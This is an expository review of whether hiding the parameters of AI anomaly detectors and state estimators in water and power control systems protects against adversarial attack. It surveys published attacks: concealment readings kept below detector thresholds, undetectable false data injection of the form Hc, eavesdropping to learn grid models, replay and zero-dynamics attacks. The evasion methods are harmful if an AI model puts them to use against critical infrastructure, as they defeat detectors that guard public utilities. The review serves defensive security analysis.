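# Keeping the Parameters of AI Models in Control Systems Secret as a Defence Against Adversarial Attack

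## Control systems, AI models and the parameters at issue

A control system uses sensors, controllers and actuators to keep a physical process in a desired state, such as keeping the water in a tank between two levels. Engineers call this hardware and its software operational technology, or OT. Operators of water networks, power grids and factories now add AI models to OT to spot faults, plan maintenance or advise staff. In an adversarial attack, an attacker crafts inputs that make such a model give a wrong output. The most direct way to craft those inputs is to calculate them from the model's weights, thresholds and settings, so one defence is to keep these parameters secret. However, secrecy can also prevent engineers, auditors and regulators from finding the model's faults.

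### From a sensor reading to an alarm

*Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition to detect attacks on C-Town, a simulated water supply system modelled on a real, medium-sized network. C-Town has 429 pipes, 11 pumps and 7 storage tanks. Nine programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers placed near the equipment, run the pumps and valves and collect readings. One of them, PLC2, reads the water level in tank T1 and sends it to PLC1, which controls two pumps. PLC1 starts the first pump when the level drops below 4 metres and the second when it drops below 1 metre.

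In a control loop, a controller interprets a sensor's measurement using a target (the "set point") and sends a command to an actuator such as a pump, valve or breaker, as NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats.

PLC2 also reports the level of T1 to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A SCADA system collects readings from scattered sites at a control centre, stores them, displays them to operators and raises alarms. In C-Town it records 43 values: tank levels, pressures, flows, and whether each pump or valve is on. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of US practice, reports that 93% of North American water utilities have a SCADA system.

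A simple alarm sounds when one reading crosses a fixed limit, whereas an anomaly detector checks whether all the readings together fit the plant's normal behaviour. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, describe a common design. Engineers train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, only on readings from normal operation. The network learns regularities that follow from the physics, for example that the water level rises after a valve opens. It therefore reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly.

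At each time step the detector subtracts the network's version of every reading from the reading itself. These differences, d₁ to dₙ for n readings, are the residuals. The detector then averages their squares:

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

The detector raises an alarm if the mean of ε over a short window exceeds a threshold, θ. For C-Town, Erba and colleagues used a window of 45 minutes. The detector's designers had set θ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data, so that normal operation would seldom exceed it. For both the window and the threshold, a more sensitive setting catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

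In one attack from the competition, a simulated intruder told PLC1 that tank T1 held only half a metre of water. Both pumps ran for 60 hours, and the tank filled to its limit of 6.5 metres and overflowed. Meanwhile, the intruder falsified the level that PLC2 reported to SCADA to hide the surge from operators. Checking T1's reported level against a fixed limit is of little use here, because the falsified level looks acceptable. A detector that has learned how pumping and tank levels move together has a better chance of catching the attack, because two pumps running for days should fill the tank, yet the reported level never shows it filling.

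To stay hidden, the intruder needs false readings that keep ε below θ. The squared residuals can add up to n times θ before the detector treats a time step as abnormal. Knowing the parameters would help because someone who knows the network and the threshold can calculate in advance how much each false reading would add to that sum.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Water detectors are one of several uses of AI in control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* sorts these uses by the Purdue model, a long-standing scheme that divides an industrial site into levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance in December 2025 with partner agencies from the United States and six other countries.

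- **Level 0, field devices.** Sensors and actuators mainly supply the data on which engineers train models.
- **Level 1, local control.** Some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models themselves, for tasks such as detecting anomalies on the spot, balancing loads or holding a known safe state.
- **Level 2, local supervision.** Models analyse SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators.
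- **Level 3, site-wide supervision.** Models use the plant's stored history to predict when equipment will need maintenance, or recommend actions to operators.
- **Levels 4 and 5, business networks.** AI agents and large language models help with workflow, and other models look for threats across office and plant data.

Real tools do not always fit into one level. *AI-Based Sensor Anomaly Detection for Collection System Sensor Networks* describes a web-based tool for wastewater networks. The tool takes data from SCADA and its stored history, compares each observed value with a deep-learning model's prediction, and flags sensors that seem faulty. Operators then look at the charts and decide whether to send someone out. Zhang and Chew (2025) worked with PUB, Singapore's national water agency, to develop a leak finder for four large networks with more than 90 sensors. It combines predictions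 learned from data with a physics-based simulation of the pipes.

According to CISA, the models at levels 0 to 3 are typically predictive, while language models are mostly used on the business side. The parameters to be kept secret therefore usually belong to fairly small, specialised models. The consequences of an attack also depend on how the model is used. An attack on a maintenance model may lead a utility to make an unnecessary repair, whereas an attack on a model inside a PLC can cause equipment to move before anyone has looked at the model's output.

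### The parameters and who holds them

The operational parameters are the values that determine how a deployed model behaves. They include much more than the weights of a neural network, and they are rarely all kept in one place. The table uses the water detector as an example. Contracts vary, so the last column shows only a typical division of work.

| Operational parameter | In the water detector | Usual holder |
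|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the autoencoder learned in training | The vendor, if the utility bought the model; the utility, if it trained its own |
| Architecture | The type of network, its layers, and how many past readings it takes in | The vendor, and the integrator if one adapted the model |
| Alarm thresholds | The threshold θ and the length of the window | The operator, often with the integrator who tuned them |
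| Input scaling | The ranges that put metres, flows and pressures on a common scale | The integrator and the operator |
| Built-in model of the plant | The learned or hand-built description of how pumps, pipes and tanks interact | The operator, and whoever built the description |

An integrator here is the contractor who fits a product into a particular plant. The table omits regulators because they do not normally keep any of these values. If regulators see the values at all, it is when an operator or vendor produces them for an audit or investigation. Operators may not see all of the values either. Some devices now come with AI built in, and a utility that buys one may never see the weights of a model its alarms depend on.

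### What the attacker knows

Researchers on adversarial attacks commonly describe an attacker's knowledge by four items. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, apply them to industrial plants:

- the training data, meaning the recorded readings from which the model learned;
- the input features, meaning the sensor values and actuator states that the model takes in;
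- the learning algorithm, including the network's architecture and the error it was built to minimise;
- the trained weights.

Erba and colleagues divide the list into the first two items, which concern the plant's data, and the last two, which concern the defence. The operational parameters belong almost entirely to the second half, since thresholds are grouped with the weights and the architecture is part of the algorithm. Keeping these parameters secret therefore leaves the first half exposed. An intruder who can listen to the traffic between the PLCs and SCADA learns which readings exist and can record weeks of normal operation, which is much the same material the defender used for training.

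A **white-box attacker** knows the operational parameters, which for Erba and colleagues are the exact model, its internal variables and the alarm thresholds. Such an attacker can run a private copy of the detector and try false readings on it until one passes. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls the white-box assumption very strong but says the main reason to make it is to test a system against the worst case. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems (2025)*, a review of work by control engineers, finds that most of this work similarly assumes the attacker has accurate knowledge of the process. The review considers this unrealistic and adds that defences designed for the worst case can make the system perform poorly in normal operation.

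A **grey-box attacker** knows some of the parameters, or the type of model and its data. Kravchik and Shabtai give the example of someone who knows the input features and the kind of neural network but not its weights. NIST's broader definition includes an attacker who has the model and all its parameters and lacks only the training data. For the purpose of judging secrecy, that attacker counts as white-box because they already have the parameters.

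A **black-box attacker** does not know the model's parameters, but papers disagree about what else this attacker can do. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks (2025)* defines the black-box attacker as someone who can send the model inputs and see its answers. Erba and colleagues rule this out because a failed test input may set off the plant's alarm. Their black-box attacker knows only that the detector relies on deep learning, and gets no feedback. These attackers differ so much that results for one are weak evidence about the other, and a black-box experiment is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the attacker could query the model.

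### What the attacker can do

An attacker must always be able to alter what a model receives in order to mislead it, however much they know about the model. Someone who has stolen the water detector's weights but cannot change any of its readings cannot mislead it. NIST lists control over a model's inputs as a capability, under a separate heading from knowledge. Control theorists had drawn a similar distinction earlier. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) rates an attacker on knowledge of the system, the ability to read its data, and the ability to disrupt it.

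Kravchik and Shabtai list the places where an intruder can interfere: the operators' displays, the SCADA workstation, the network, the PLCs, the sensors and the actuators. An intruder seldom controls all of them. Someone who has taken over PLC2 in C-Town can falsify the level of T1, but PLC1 will still report the true pump flows, and the false level has to agree with them. Erba and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of attacker: one who can read and change every value, one who can read every value but change only one substation's readings, and one who can read and change only that substation's readings.

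Some attacks need this power and almost no knowledge. In a replay attack, the intruder records readings while the plant is running normally and sends them again while it is running abnormally, without knowing how the detector works. A plant that authenticated every sensor signal could stop false readings of this kind even if its parameters were public. Erba and colleagues point out that this would add costs to normal operation, and much of the equipment in the field is decades old and doesn't support authentication.

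An attacker who can alter inputs but lacks the parameters has three ways to make up for it:

- **Surrogate.** The attacker builds or downloads a stand-in model, calculates the attack on that, and hopes that it also works on the real one (a transfer attack).
- **Queries.** The attacker submits many inputs to the real model and uses its answers to home in on one that misleads it.
- **Extraction.** The attacker recovers the hidden parameters, or a close copy of the model, from its outputs or from physical emissions such as the power drawn by the chip.

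### Reading and altering

Secrecy limits who can read the parameters. Preventing people from changing them is a separate task, although an intruder can do both in one break-in. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory last updated in July 2026, describes such break-ins in several sectors, including water. The intruders first copied project files, which hold a controller's program, from PLCs to their own servers. They then changed and deleted parts of the logic, disabled shutdown and alarm functions, and falsified what operators saw on their screens. The files contained conventional control logic rather than a learned model, but the same two steps, reading and then changing, would apply to a detector's weights and thresholds.

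Preventing changes to parameters and keeping them secret also require different measures. The advisory recommends setting the physical switch on Rockwell controllers to "run", which blocks remote reprogramming but cannot make a copied file secret again. Hiding the value of θ doesn't help against an intruder who can raise it, because that intruder has no need to craft readings that stay below the threshold. According to NIST's guide, OT security usually ranks integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, so a plant may have good reasons to spend money on preventing changes before it spends on secrecy.

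With tampering set aside, the claim to be tested is that restricting who may read a deployed model's operational parameters prevents crafted attacks on it without reducing expert scrutiny too much. The first part is false if attackers without the parameters do nearly as well as those who have them, or if they can recover the parameters anyway. The second part is harder to measure. It depends on whether the people denied access would have found faults that the vendor and operator missed, and whether they could have found them in another way, such as by testing the model without seeing inside it.

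## Mathematical results on what an attacker gains from the parameters

An attacker who knows a detector's weights can succeed with smaller changes to the readings than one who has to guess the weights. For simple models, basic arithmetic gives the size of that advantage. Control engineers have also worked out how long an attacker without the parameters must eavesdrop to make up for not having them. Most of their results assume a linear system, in which doubling an input doubles its effect, but real plants are only roughly linear.

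### A detector with one weight per sensor

A detector might multiply each of 100 sensor readings by a weight and add up the products to get a score. The score is w·x, where x is the list of readings and w is the list of weights, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In this example, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and an intruder's activity has pushed the score 0.5 above the threshold. The intruder wants to silence the alarm while falsifying the readings as little as possible.

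An intruder who knows w can shift every reading by 0.05, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so 100 of them lower it by the full 0.5. An intruder who doesn't know the signs can only guess them, and most of the changes then cancel out. The typical total change is 0.005 × √100 = 0.05, a tenth of what the intruder needs, and half the time it moves the score the wrong way. Shifts of 0.05 would succeed only if all 100 guesses were right, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

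For n sensors with weights of equal size, the advantage is √n. It would be between six and seven for the 43 values that C-Town's SCADA system records, and 100 for a model with 10,000 inputs.

However, this compares complete knowledge with complete ignorance, and an intruder with a surrogate model has something in between. The cosine similarity, r, between the surrogate's weights and the real ones measures how well they agree: it is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If the intruder shifts the readings by a distance D in the direction the surrogate recommends, the score falls by D × ‖w‖ × r, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. (Both lengths are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of squares.) To lower the score by 0.5, the intruder therefore needs

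D = 0.5 / (‖w‖ × r)

With the true weights, r is 1. An intruder using a surrogate therefore needs 1/r times the perturbation needed with the true weights. If the surrogate has 75 of the 100 signs right, r is (75 − 25)/100 = 0.5, and the intruder has to shift each sensor by 0.1 instead of 0.05, which is only twice as much. With 60 signs right, r is 0.2 and the shift is 0.25, five times as much as with the true weights.

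An intruder with a surrogate also doesn't know r or how far the score is above the threshold. They can't tell when they have changed the readings enough, so they may have to overshoot, and larger changes are more likely to set off other checks. In this example, protecting 90 of the 100 sensors from tampering enlarges the false readings as much as hiding every weight. An intruder who knows w but can falsify only 10 sensors must shift each by 0.5, which is also the shift per sensor that a guesser with access to all 100 would typically need.

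### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no single weight for each sensor, because the effect of one reading depends on the others. For small changes, though, its score behaves almost like a linear one. If f(x) is the score and δ a small change to the readings, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

The gradient, ∇f(x), takes the place of w and lists how quickly the score changes with each reading. Anyone with the network's weights and architecture can calculate it exactly by backpropagation, the procedure engineers use in training.

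In the water detector, the score is ε. If g(x) is the autoencoder's version of the n readings and d = x − g(x) is the list of residuals, the gradient is

∇ε = (2/n) (I − J)ᵀ d

where I is the identity matrix and J is a table of how strongly each reproduced reading responds to each input. Someone who knows only that the detector is an autoencoder can write down this formula but can't fill in g or J. A surrogate autoencoder supplies estimates of both, and the 1/r rule applies with r as the similarity between the two gradients.

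The rule is less reliable here than for the linear detector. The gradient changes as the readings change, so the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates it after each one. The surrogate therefore has to stay accurate along the whole path. The algebra also does not determine r for two separately trained networks, so it can only be measured through experiments on real models.

### False readings that fit the grid

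Power grid operators use a different kind of check, and an attacker who knows the right parameters can leave its alarm score unchanged. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes the attack in full, following a shorter version in 2009.

A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so its software works out the missing quantities from meter readings. This is called state estimation. In its linear form, the software assumes that

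z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state (mainly the voltage angle at each junction, or "bus"), and e is measurement error. The matrix H describes how each meter responds to the state, and it follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. It is therefore a built-in model of the plant, although engineers derive it from physics and don't train it on data.

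The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and calculates the residual, z − Hx̂. If the residual is longer than a threshold, τ, the software concludes that some readings are bad. Now suppose an attacker picks any list of errors c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The false readings agree perfectly with a grid in a different state, so the check cannot distinguish them from true ones.

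The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold τ, the current readings or the error rates of the meters for this. Hiding or tightening the threshold therefore doesn't prevent the attack, and any protection from secrecy has to come from keeping H secret.

The attacker also needs to control only a small share of the grid's meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. To put a chosen error into one state variable, the attacker had to falsify only 10 meters in most cases. When any undetectable error would do and the attacker could choose which four meters to falsify, an ordinary PC found a working attack in about 110 milliseconds.

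Liu and colleagues also list practical obstacles to an attack. Power companies normally keep the current grid configuration in well-guarded control centres, and it changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures. Experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids.

### An attacker with the wrong model

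*Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (2017) breaks a full copy of H down into the grid's topology, the properties of its lines, and the placement of the units that report readings. *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) examines an attacker who has only an old or estimated copy, H + ΔH, and adds (H + ΔH)c to the readings. The Hc part does not change the residual, so only the part due to the error, ΔHc, can show up in it.

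In an example with one state variable and three sensors, the sensors' true gains are (1, 2, 3), meaning that when the state rises by 1, the readings rise by 1, 2 and 3. The attacker wrongly assumes gains of (1, 1, 1) and adds c to every reading. The change in the state that best fits the altered readings is 6/14, or about 0.43, times c. That change would move the readings by 0.43c, 0.86c and 1.29c, but each moved by c. The differences are 0.57c, 0.14c and −0.29c, which give a residual of length about 0.65c.

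The cosine similarity between the assumed and true gains is 0.93. Against the linear detector, an attacker using a surrogate that close to the true weights would need only 8% more perturbation than one using the true weights. Here, the mismatch leaves 38% of the attack's length in the residual, and the alarm sounds once c is large enough. Ignoring measurement noise, the attacker can move the estimate by at most about 0.65τ, whereas an attacker who knows the true gains can move it without limit. Hiding the parameters therefore gives more protection when the attacker has to produce readings that are consistent with each other than when they only have to lower a score.

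### Learning the grid from its readings

In the same three-sensor example, this protection may not last. An eavesdropper who has never seen H can learn by watching the readings for a while that the second sensor always moves twice as far as the first, and the third three times as far. The attacker needs only these ratios to stay hidden. The scale of the gains affects only the size of the error the attack adds to the estimate.

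Researchers call attacks of this kind "blind" or data-driven. The survey *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016) traces how researchers moved away from assuming an all-knowing attacker. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad argued that a realistic attacker has incomplete information because they don't know in real time, for example, which circuit breakers are open. Esmalifalak and co-authors then studied attackers with no prior knowledge of the grid's layout. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) gives conditions under which an attacker can work from measurements alone. It also describes a variant that causes the software to discard good readings.

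For a whole grid, the eavesdropper calculates how strongly each pair of readings varies together. The grid's state has far fewer dimensions than there are meters, so most of the variation in the readings follows a small number of patterns, and measurement noise accounts for the rest. Any combination of these patterns has the form Hc, so an attacker who has found them can build undetectable attacks without knowing H.

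*Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Kammoun and colleagues, 2020) examines how much data such an attack needs. Earlier methods worked well only with very long recordings. A test grid with 118 buses has 490 measurements, so collecting ten snapshots per measurement, at one snapshot a minute, takes about 80 hours. Operators may well have reconfigured the grid by then.

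Random matrix theory predicts that an attacker with T snapshots of M measurements can recover a pattern only if its strength relative to the noise exceeds √(M/T). Lakshminarayana and colleagues therefore have the attacker discard the weaker patterns. The attack that is hardest to detect for a given effect uses only the strongest pattern, which is also the one the attacker estimates most accurately. In simulations on a 14-bus grid, this attack was much less likely to trigger an alarm than the older method, which uses every pattern. With twice as many snapshots as measurements, it doubled the error in the operator's estimate with a 20% chance of detection, even when the software used the more realistic nonlinear (AC) equations. Recording that much data from a 118-bus grid would take about 16 hours.

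An attacker who doesn't know H usually has to falsify more meters than one who does. Someone who knows H can search all possible attacks for one that involves very few meters, whereas someone restricted to the best-learned patterns has fewer attacks to choose from. This matters because altering network traffic is harder than reading it. The disadvantage shrinks as the recording gets longer, and with enough data the attacker can use every pattern. Lakshminarayana and co-authors also assume that the attacker can read every measurement with none missing, and that H doesn't change during the recording.

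Attackers may not need to learn the line parameters. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) presents an attack on the nonlinear form of state estimation that can target chosen state variables without using the parameters of any line.

### Changing the parameters in secret

If an eavesdropper needs hours to learn the grid, the operator can try to change it before the eavesdropper finishes, which is known as moving-target defence. Some transmission lines carry D-FACTS devices, which can adjust a line's reactance (its opposition to changes in alternating current). Changing the reactances changes H, so an attack built on the old H may leave a residual.

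*Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) assumes that the operator encrypts the commands to the devices that change the reactance of power lines, and changes their settings faster than an attacker can relearn them. These devices can typically change a line's reactance by no more than 20–50%.

A secret change to the gains helps only if it alters their ratios. In the three-sensor example, if the operator raises the third gain from 3 to 4, an attacker who still uses (1, 2, 3) leaves a residual of about 0.49c. If the operator instead raises all three gains by a fifth, the ratios stay the same and the attack remains invisible, even though every gain in the attacker's copy is wrong.

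For the same reason, Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018) point out in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* that random changes to a real grid can't guarantee detection. They give criteria for choosing effective changes, and find that these can noticeably raise the cost of running the grid. Operators normally set power flows to keep costs low, and a change large enough to expose an attacker can move the grid away from its lowest-cost setting.

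*Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2019) proves that changing a grid's line parameters can block every attack built on the old ones only if the grid has at least twice as many lines as state variables. The operator must also change more lines than there are state variables, and those lines must together reach every bus. The 14-bus test grid has 20 lines and would need 26, while the 118-bus grid has 186 and would need 234. On both, some attacks built on the old parameters will always get through, although a well-chosen change can reduce their number.

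### Which attacks need a model

State estimation treats each moment separately, but most control systems must also account for how a plant changes over time. Teixeira and colleagues analysed attacks on such systems using their ratings of an attacker's knowledge, access to data ("disclosure") and power to interfere ("disruption"). Each attack is a point in the "attack space" defined by these three ratings.

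They then staged four of the attacks on a laboratory rig in which two pumps fill four connected water tanks. A computer controlled the pumps over a wireless network, and an anomaly detector compared the sensor readings with a model of the tanks.

| Attack | Knowledge of the system | Data the attacker reads | What the attacker alters | Result on the tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks 90% of sensor messages | No alarm, and little effect on the water levels |
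| Replay | None for the false readings | The sensor to be falsified | One sensor, plus a tap on tank 4 | Tank 4 emptied without an alarm |
| Bias injection | How the plant and detector respond to a constant error | None | One pump command and one sensor | Tank 4 overflowed after about 155 seconds without an alarm |
| Zero-dynamics | An exact model of the plant | None | Both pump commands | Tank 3 emptied after about 25 seconds, before the alarm |

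The replay attack required a little more knowledge than the table shows. The attacker could falsify only one of the two sensors, and so had to steal water from a tank that didn't affect the other sensor. To choose that tank, the attacker needed to know how the pipes connect, which someone could learn from a drawing or a site visit, but didn't need any of the detector's parameters.

In a bias injection attack, the attacker adds a constant error to some signals. They look for the error that moves the plant furthest while keeping the residual below the alarm threshold, then introduce it gradually to avoid a sudden jump. To calculate this error, they need to know the threshold and how strongly a constant error affects both the plant and the detector. Hiding the detector's parameters would hinder this attack more directly than the other three.

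The zero-dynamics attack works only on plants where a particular sequence of commands can change the internal state while its effects on the measured outputs cancel out. If the sequence grows over time, it eventually drives the plant into a dangerous state. The attacker needs an exact model of the plant but no knowledge of the controller or detector. In theory, the attack is invisible to any detector that relies on those outputs, so hiding the detector's weights and thresholds does not help. On the rig, the plant stopped behaving as the linear model predicted once the tank was empty and a pump had reached its limit. This set off the alarm, but too late to prevent the damage.

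### Learning a plant by eavesdropping

A replay attacker knows nothing about the plant, and a zero-dynamics attacker knows its equations exactly. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied an attacker who starts with little knowledge and learns more by listening. Their simplest plant has a single state, X, which changes at each time step k:

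Xₖ₊₁ = aXₖ + Uₖ + Wₖ

Here U is the controller's command, W is a random disturbance, and a is the plant's gain, which determines how much of the current state carries over to the next step. Only the controller knows a. The attacker knows the form of the equation and the variance of the disturbance, and can read every state and command.

For the first L steps, the attacker only listens and computes an estimate, â, of the gain. The attacker then takes over both channels, sending harmful commands to the plant and false readings to the controller. The false readings come from a simulation of the plant that uses â, so they respond properly to the controller's commands, which recorded readings would not.

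The controller checks whether the unexplained part of the readings has the right variance, within a tolerance δ. Over a long test, the attacker's error adds (â − a)²/β to that variance, where 1/β is the average squared size of the false readings. The attacker therefore stays hidden if

|â − a| < √(δβ)

In other words, an approximate value of the secret is enough, and the detector's own tolerance determines how approximate it can be. For an attacker who estimates the gain by least squares, a standard method, Khojasteh and colleagues prove that the probability of staying hidden is at least

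1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2)

One example uses δ = 0.1 and β = 1.1, for which the formula guarantees the attacker about a 30% chance after 20 observations, 75% after 40 and 99% after 100. In a separate simulation, an attacker who had listened for 8 steps did better than one who replayed a 20-step recording.

They also prove an upper limit, which holds whatever learning method the attacker uses. If the attacker knows only that a lies somewhere between −R and R, the probability of deception is at most

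(I + 1) / log₂(R/√(δβ))

where I is the information, in bits, that the recorded data carry about a. The less the data reveal and the wider the range of possible gains, the lower the limit.

In practice the guarantee is weak. Even if the data revealed nothing, so that I was zero, R would have to be about 1,000 times the error that the detector tolerates to hold the attacker's chances to 10%. In the example above, R is 0.9, which is less than three times that error. An attacker who guessed that a was zero, without listening, would stay hidden 37% of the time. Keeping a parameter secret protects little if the attacker already knows roughly what its value must be, and engineers can often make a fair guess about a pump or a tank.

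### Adding a signal to slow the attacker down

The controller can try to make learning harder by adding an extra signal to its commands, which Khojasteh and co-authors call a privacy-enhancing signal. In one simulation, they added random signals with variances of 9 and 16 to a plant whose natural disturbance had a variance of 1. For any given listening time, the attacker's success rate fell, and it fell further with the stronger signal. The success rate still rose as the attacker listened for longer.

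The signal also disturbs the plant. With the controller in that simulation, the state would normally have a variance of 1, and the plant equation implies that the added signals raise this to 10 and 17. Few operators of a water tank or a generator would accept that much variation.

Extra noise does not always help, because a strong signal can make the plant's response stand out from the natural disturbance, which speeds up some learning methods. Khojasteh and co-authors therefore give a condition that a signal must meet to lower the upper limit on deception. One design that meets it subtracts a fixed share of the plant's predictable movement, which leaves the attacker less to learn from. In their simulations, this design reduced deception but raised the control cost, which combines how far the state strays and how hard the actuators work.

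In a later paper with the same main title, *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) show that for a given level of confidence in detection, the time an attacker can stay hidden is roughly proportional to the time they have spent eavesdropping. The controller can detect them sooner by using stronger control signals, because any error in the attacker's model then has a larger effect, but this takes energy. This method cannot detect an attacker who learns the gain exactly.

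### Plants that are not linear

These proofs assume an attacker who can read every sensor and command, knows that the plant is linear, and knows the statistics of the noise. A real intruder may have only part of this, so these assumptions favour the attacker. The proofs also favour the defender by assuming that the controller knows the plant perfectly, which few operators could claim.

In a plant with several states, the attacker can't learn how a part behaves if the controller's commands never exercise it. An operator could deliberately avoid commands that exercise certain parts, although its own engineers need varied data to keep their model accurate.

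For nonlinear plants, Khojasteh and colleagues let the attacker use a more flexible learning method, Gaussian process regression. In a simulated plant with one state, an attacker who had listened for 100 steps again did better than one who replayed 100 steps. The proof is much weaker than the one for linear plants, because it covers only a takeover of fixed length after a listening phase that grows without limit, and the attacker must already know which family of functions the plant belongs to. Khojasteh and colleagues suggest that complicated nonlinear behaviour could itself be a defence, because the attacker would have much more to learn.

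Other work on nonlinear systems has often assumed that the attacker has some inside information. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (November 2026) points out that an earlier machine-learning method for generating stealthy attacks still required access, during training, to the estimator's gains and internal state estimates. An operator could keep these operational parameters secret, but an eavesdropper on a linear grid does not need them.

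## Security principles and game theory on secrecy as a defence

Cryptography's usual rule is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a small key. By that rule, an operator shouldn't count on hidden weights unless weights work like a key, and in several ways they don't. However, the rule comes from a field where attackers can try repeatedly, while an intruder in a plant may get only one attempt. Defenders can use game theory to calculate what they lose by disclosing a single fact about a model.

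### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for years. Four are that it be unbreakable in practice, work by telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use. The other two concern secrecy: the system must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands, and its users must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

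Kerckhoffs used "the system" to mean its tables, code dictionaries and machines. The French army then used a code dictionary, and he thought the need to keep it secret was reason enough to drop it. If many officers carried a copy, the enemy could capture one in any engagement, without a traitor's help. He wrote that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his side retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs also wanted military schools to teach the method openly, because officers who had learned to break codes would make fewer of the mistakes that give keys away.

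Petitcolas (2023) says more generally in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any secret is a point where a system can break, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Neither version requires designers to publish their designs, so an operator can keep a detector's weights private and still follow the principle, provided the plant would stay safe if the weights leaked.

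### Whether weights work like a key

A good cryptographic key is short, random and easy to replace. A modern 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A nearly correct copy of a key is useless, because decrypting a message with even one wrong bit in the key gives gibberish.

A detector's weights, by contrast, come from training on the plant's data, so to replace them engineers have to train a new network, reset its threshold and test it. The new network learns the same regularities from the same plant, so false readings that an intruder calculated from the old weights may well get past it too. An approximate copy of the weights is also useful to an attacker. In the earlier example of a linear detector, an intruder whose surrogate had 75 of 100 signs right needed false readings only twice as large as with the true weights.

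The vendor, the integrator and the operator may all hold copies of the weights, which creates the same problem Kerckhoffs saw in code dictionaries. He also warned armies not to rely on being able to change keys during a long campaign, and retraining a model is far harder than changing a key.

Keeping the alarm threshold θ secret gives little protection, even though θ is more like a key in that it is one number and an engineer can change it in minutes. Operators will tolerate only so many false alarms and missed attacks, which confines θ to a narrow range. An intruder can therefore assume a value at the low end of that range and lose little of the attack's effect. A cryptographic key that authenticates a sensor's messages fits the principle much better, because the operator can replace it without changing the model.

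### When hiding more than the key helps

Kerckhoffs wrote about messages that an enemy could copy and study at leisure. Other attackers may have less time, skill or equipment, and extra work may deter them. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) explores this possibility by modelling attackers with limited logical and programming abilities.

Peter Swire, a US law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, spent several years studying when disclosure helps security. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) says one way to frame his work is to ask how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his main article. Disclosing a fact can help attackers by pointing out a weakness and help defenders by showing them how to fix it. Open-source software is the standard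 case where disclosure mostly helps defenders, because there are many users and nobody can reach them all privately. In a military setting, disclosure mostly helps attackers, because commanders know who their defenders are and can order them to install a fix.

Like an army, a water utility knows who its engineers are and can tell them about a flaw in private. But the comparison fails if none of them has the expertise to find the flaw, because outsiders can then help.

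In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) argues that how well hiding works depends on whether the attackers are attacking for the first time, how much they learn from an attempt, and whether they can tell others. In his example, a pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but later ones will hear about it and walk around it. Hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort, so hidden tricks there soon stop working. A defender can regain the advantage by changing what is hidden between attacks, as moving-target defence tries to do in power grids.

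### A plant that may face only one attack

Swire suggests that hidden defences may work very well for the US power grid. Attackers might have to disable several control centres in a particular order. They can't rehearse this, and probing one part of the grid would not show them how the whole would respond. In an exchange in *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), the security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's reasoning about software, arguing that an attacker can run a program as many times as they need. Swire answered that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's system and they lack continuous access to it.

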